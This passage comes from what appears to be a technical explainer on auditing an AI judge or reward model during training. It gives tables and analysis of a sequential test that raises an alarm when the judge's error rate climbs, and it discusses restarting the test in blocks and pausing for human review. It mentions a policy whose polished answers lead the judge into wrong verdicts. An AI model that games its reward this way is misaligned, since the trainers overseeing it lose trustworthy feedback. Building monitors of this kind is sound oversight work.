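| Policy | Accepted error rate | Audits until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| β = 4 | 19% | 83 |
| β = 2 | 36% | 17 |
| β = 1 | 75% | 6 |

The test detects large increases in the error rate quickly but can miss small ones. At an error rate of 15%, it takes nearly 800 audits on average to raise an alarm. Below about 14.5%, the score tends to fall, so the test may never raise one. With multipliers closer to 1, the test can detect smaller increases but reacts more slowly to large ones.

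A long period of good results also delays the alarm. After 200 audits with an error rate of 5%, the score is typically about 0.0000002. If the rate then jumps to 36%, the score takes about 106 audits to reach 20, instead of 17. The developer can avoid this delay by dividing training into blocks and restarting the score at the start of each. With ten blocks, raising the alarm level from 20 to 200 keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the test then detects an increase to 36% in about 30 audits.

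When the alarm goes off, the developer should pause training and stop accepting the judge's verdicts without human review. A fresh calibration set from the current policy then shows whether a stricter threshold would be enough. In the example with polished answers, a stricter threshold would not be enough at β = 1, because almost all the judge's verdicts at 88% confidence are wrong and very few pairs have higher confidence. The developer would have to retrain the reward model on pairs from the audits before the model could again decide many pairs without people.

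Adaptive conformal inference would adjust the threshold continuously, but it needs a label for every accepted pair. Audits need far fewer labels. Thirty audits may be enough to detect a problem, but if raters deliver labels once a week, the developer won't see the results until the next delivery. The run by Xu and colleagues had only 76 batches, so a similar run could finish before the first audits came back. To catch the problem in time, the developer has to pause training at the end of each block until people have judged its audits.
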